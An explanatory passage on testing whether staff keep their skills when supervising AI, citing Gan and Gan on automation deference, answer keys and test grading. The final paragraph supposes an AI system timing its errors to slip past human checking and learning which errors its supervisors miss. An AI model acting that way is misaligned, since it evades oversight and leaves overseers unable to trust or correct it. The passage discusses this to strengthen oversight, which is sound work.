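Some critics would rather spend the time teaching people to supervise AI, since that is now their job. For much work they are right. Someone who oversees fraud-screening software, for example, would gain only a little from practice at judging payments one by one. But a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which Gan and Gan cite, found that neither training nor instructions had stopped people from deferring to automated aids.

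An organisation can test both abilities in one session by scoring people without the AI, people with it, and the AI alone. Gan and Gan's model uses the first and last scores to predict how well people should do with the AI. If they do worse than predicted, they may be deferring to the AI, or it may be giving them answers they already knew. A poor score without the AI suggests people need practice, while a good score without it but a disappointing one with it suggests they need to supervise it better.

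### May AI write or mark the tests?

A good test needs many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that don't can show whether an organisation is far below a demanding standard, but not how much skill it lost in a single period. Cases are also hard to reuse, because staff remember them and tell each other about them. AI could write new scenarios, plant faults in copies of software and vary old cases far more cheaply than examiners.

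An AI system should not decide the right answers in a test of whether people can work without it. Suppose the organisers of a mammography test use the hospital's own AI to write the answer key, and it misses two cancers. A reader who finds them is marked as raising two false alarms, while a reader who also misses them can get a perfect score. The test would reward people for agreeing with the system they may one day have to replace. Gan and Gan raise a similar concern about checking, because a human reviewer and a second AI model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. Using another supplier's model reduces this risk but does not remove it.

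The correct answers should come from something independent of any AI, such as a biopsy, a confirmed fraud or a fault an engineer planted and checked. Ordinary software can then mark the test by comparing responses with those answers. Grading written explanations and repair plans takes judgement. AI could grade these first if human examiners regraded a sample, including some passes, and decided every failure themselves. The FAA similarly has someone observe its check pilots every 24 months.

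An AI system should not help write or mark a test meant to prepare people to distrust that system. Gan and Gan mention that a system could time its errors to coincide with interruptions in checking. A system capable of that could also learn from the test which errors its supervisors fail to notice. Examiners would have to keep the cases and results where the system could not read them, and run the test on equipment that works when the AI is off.
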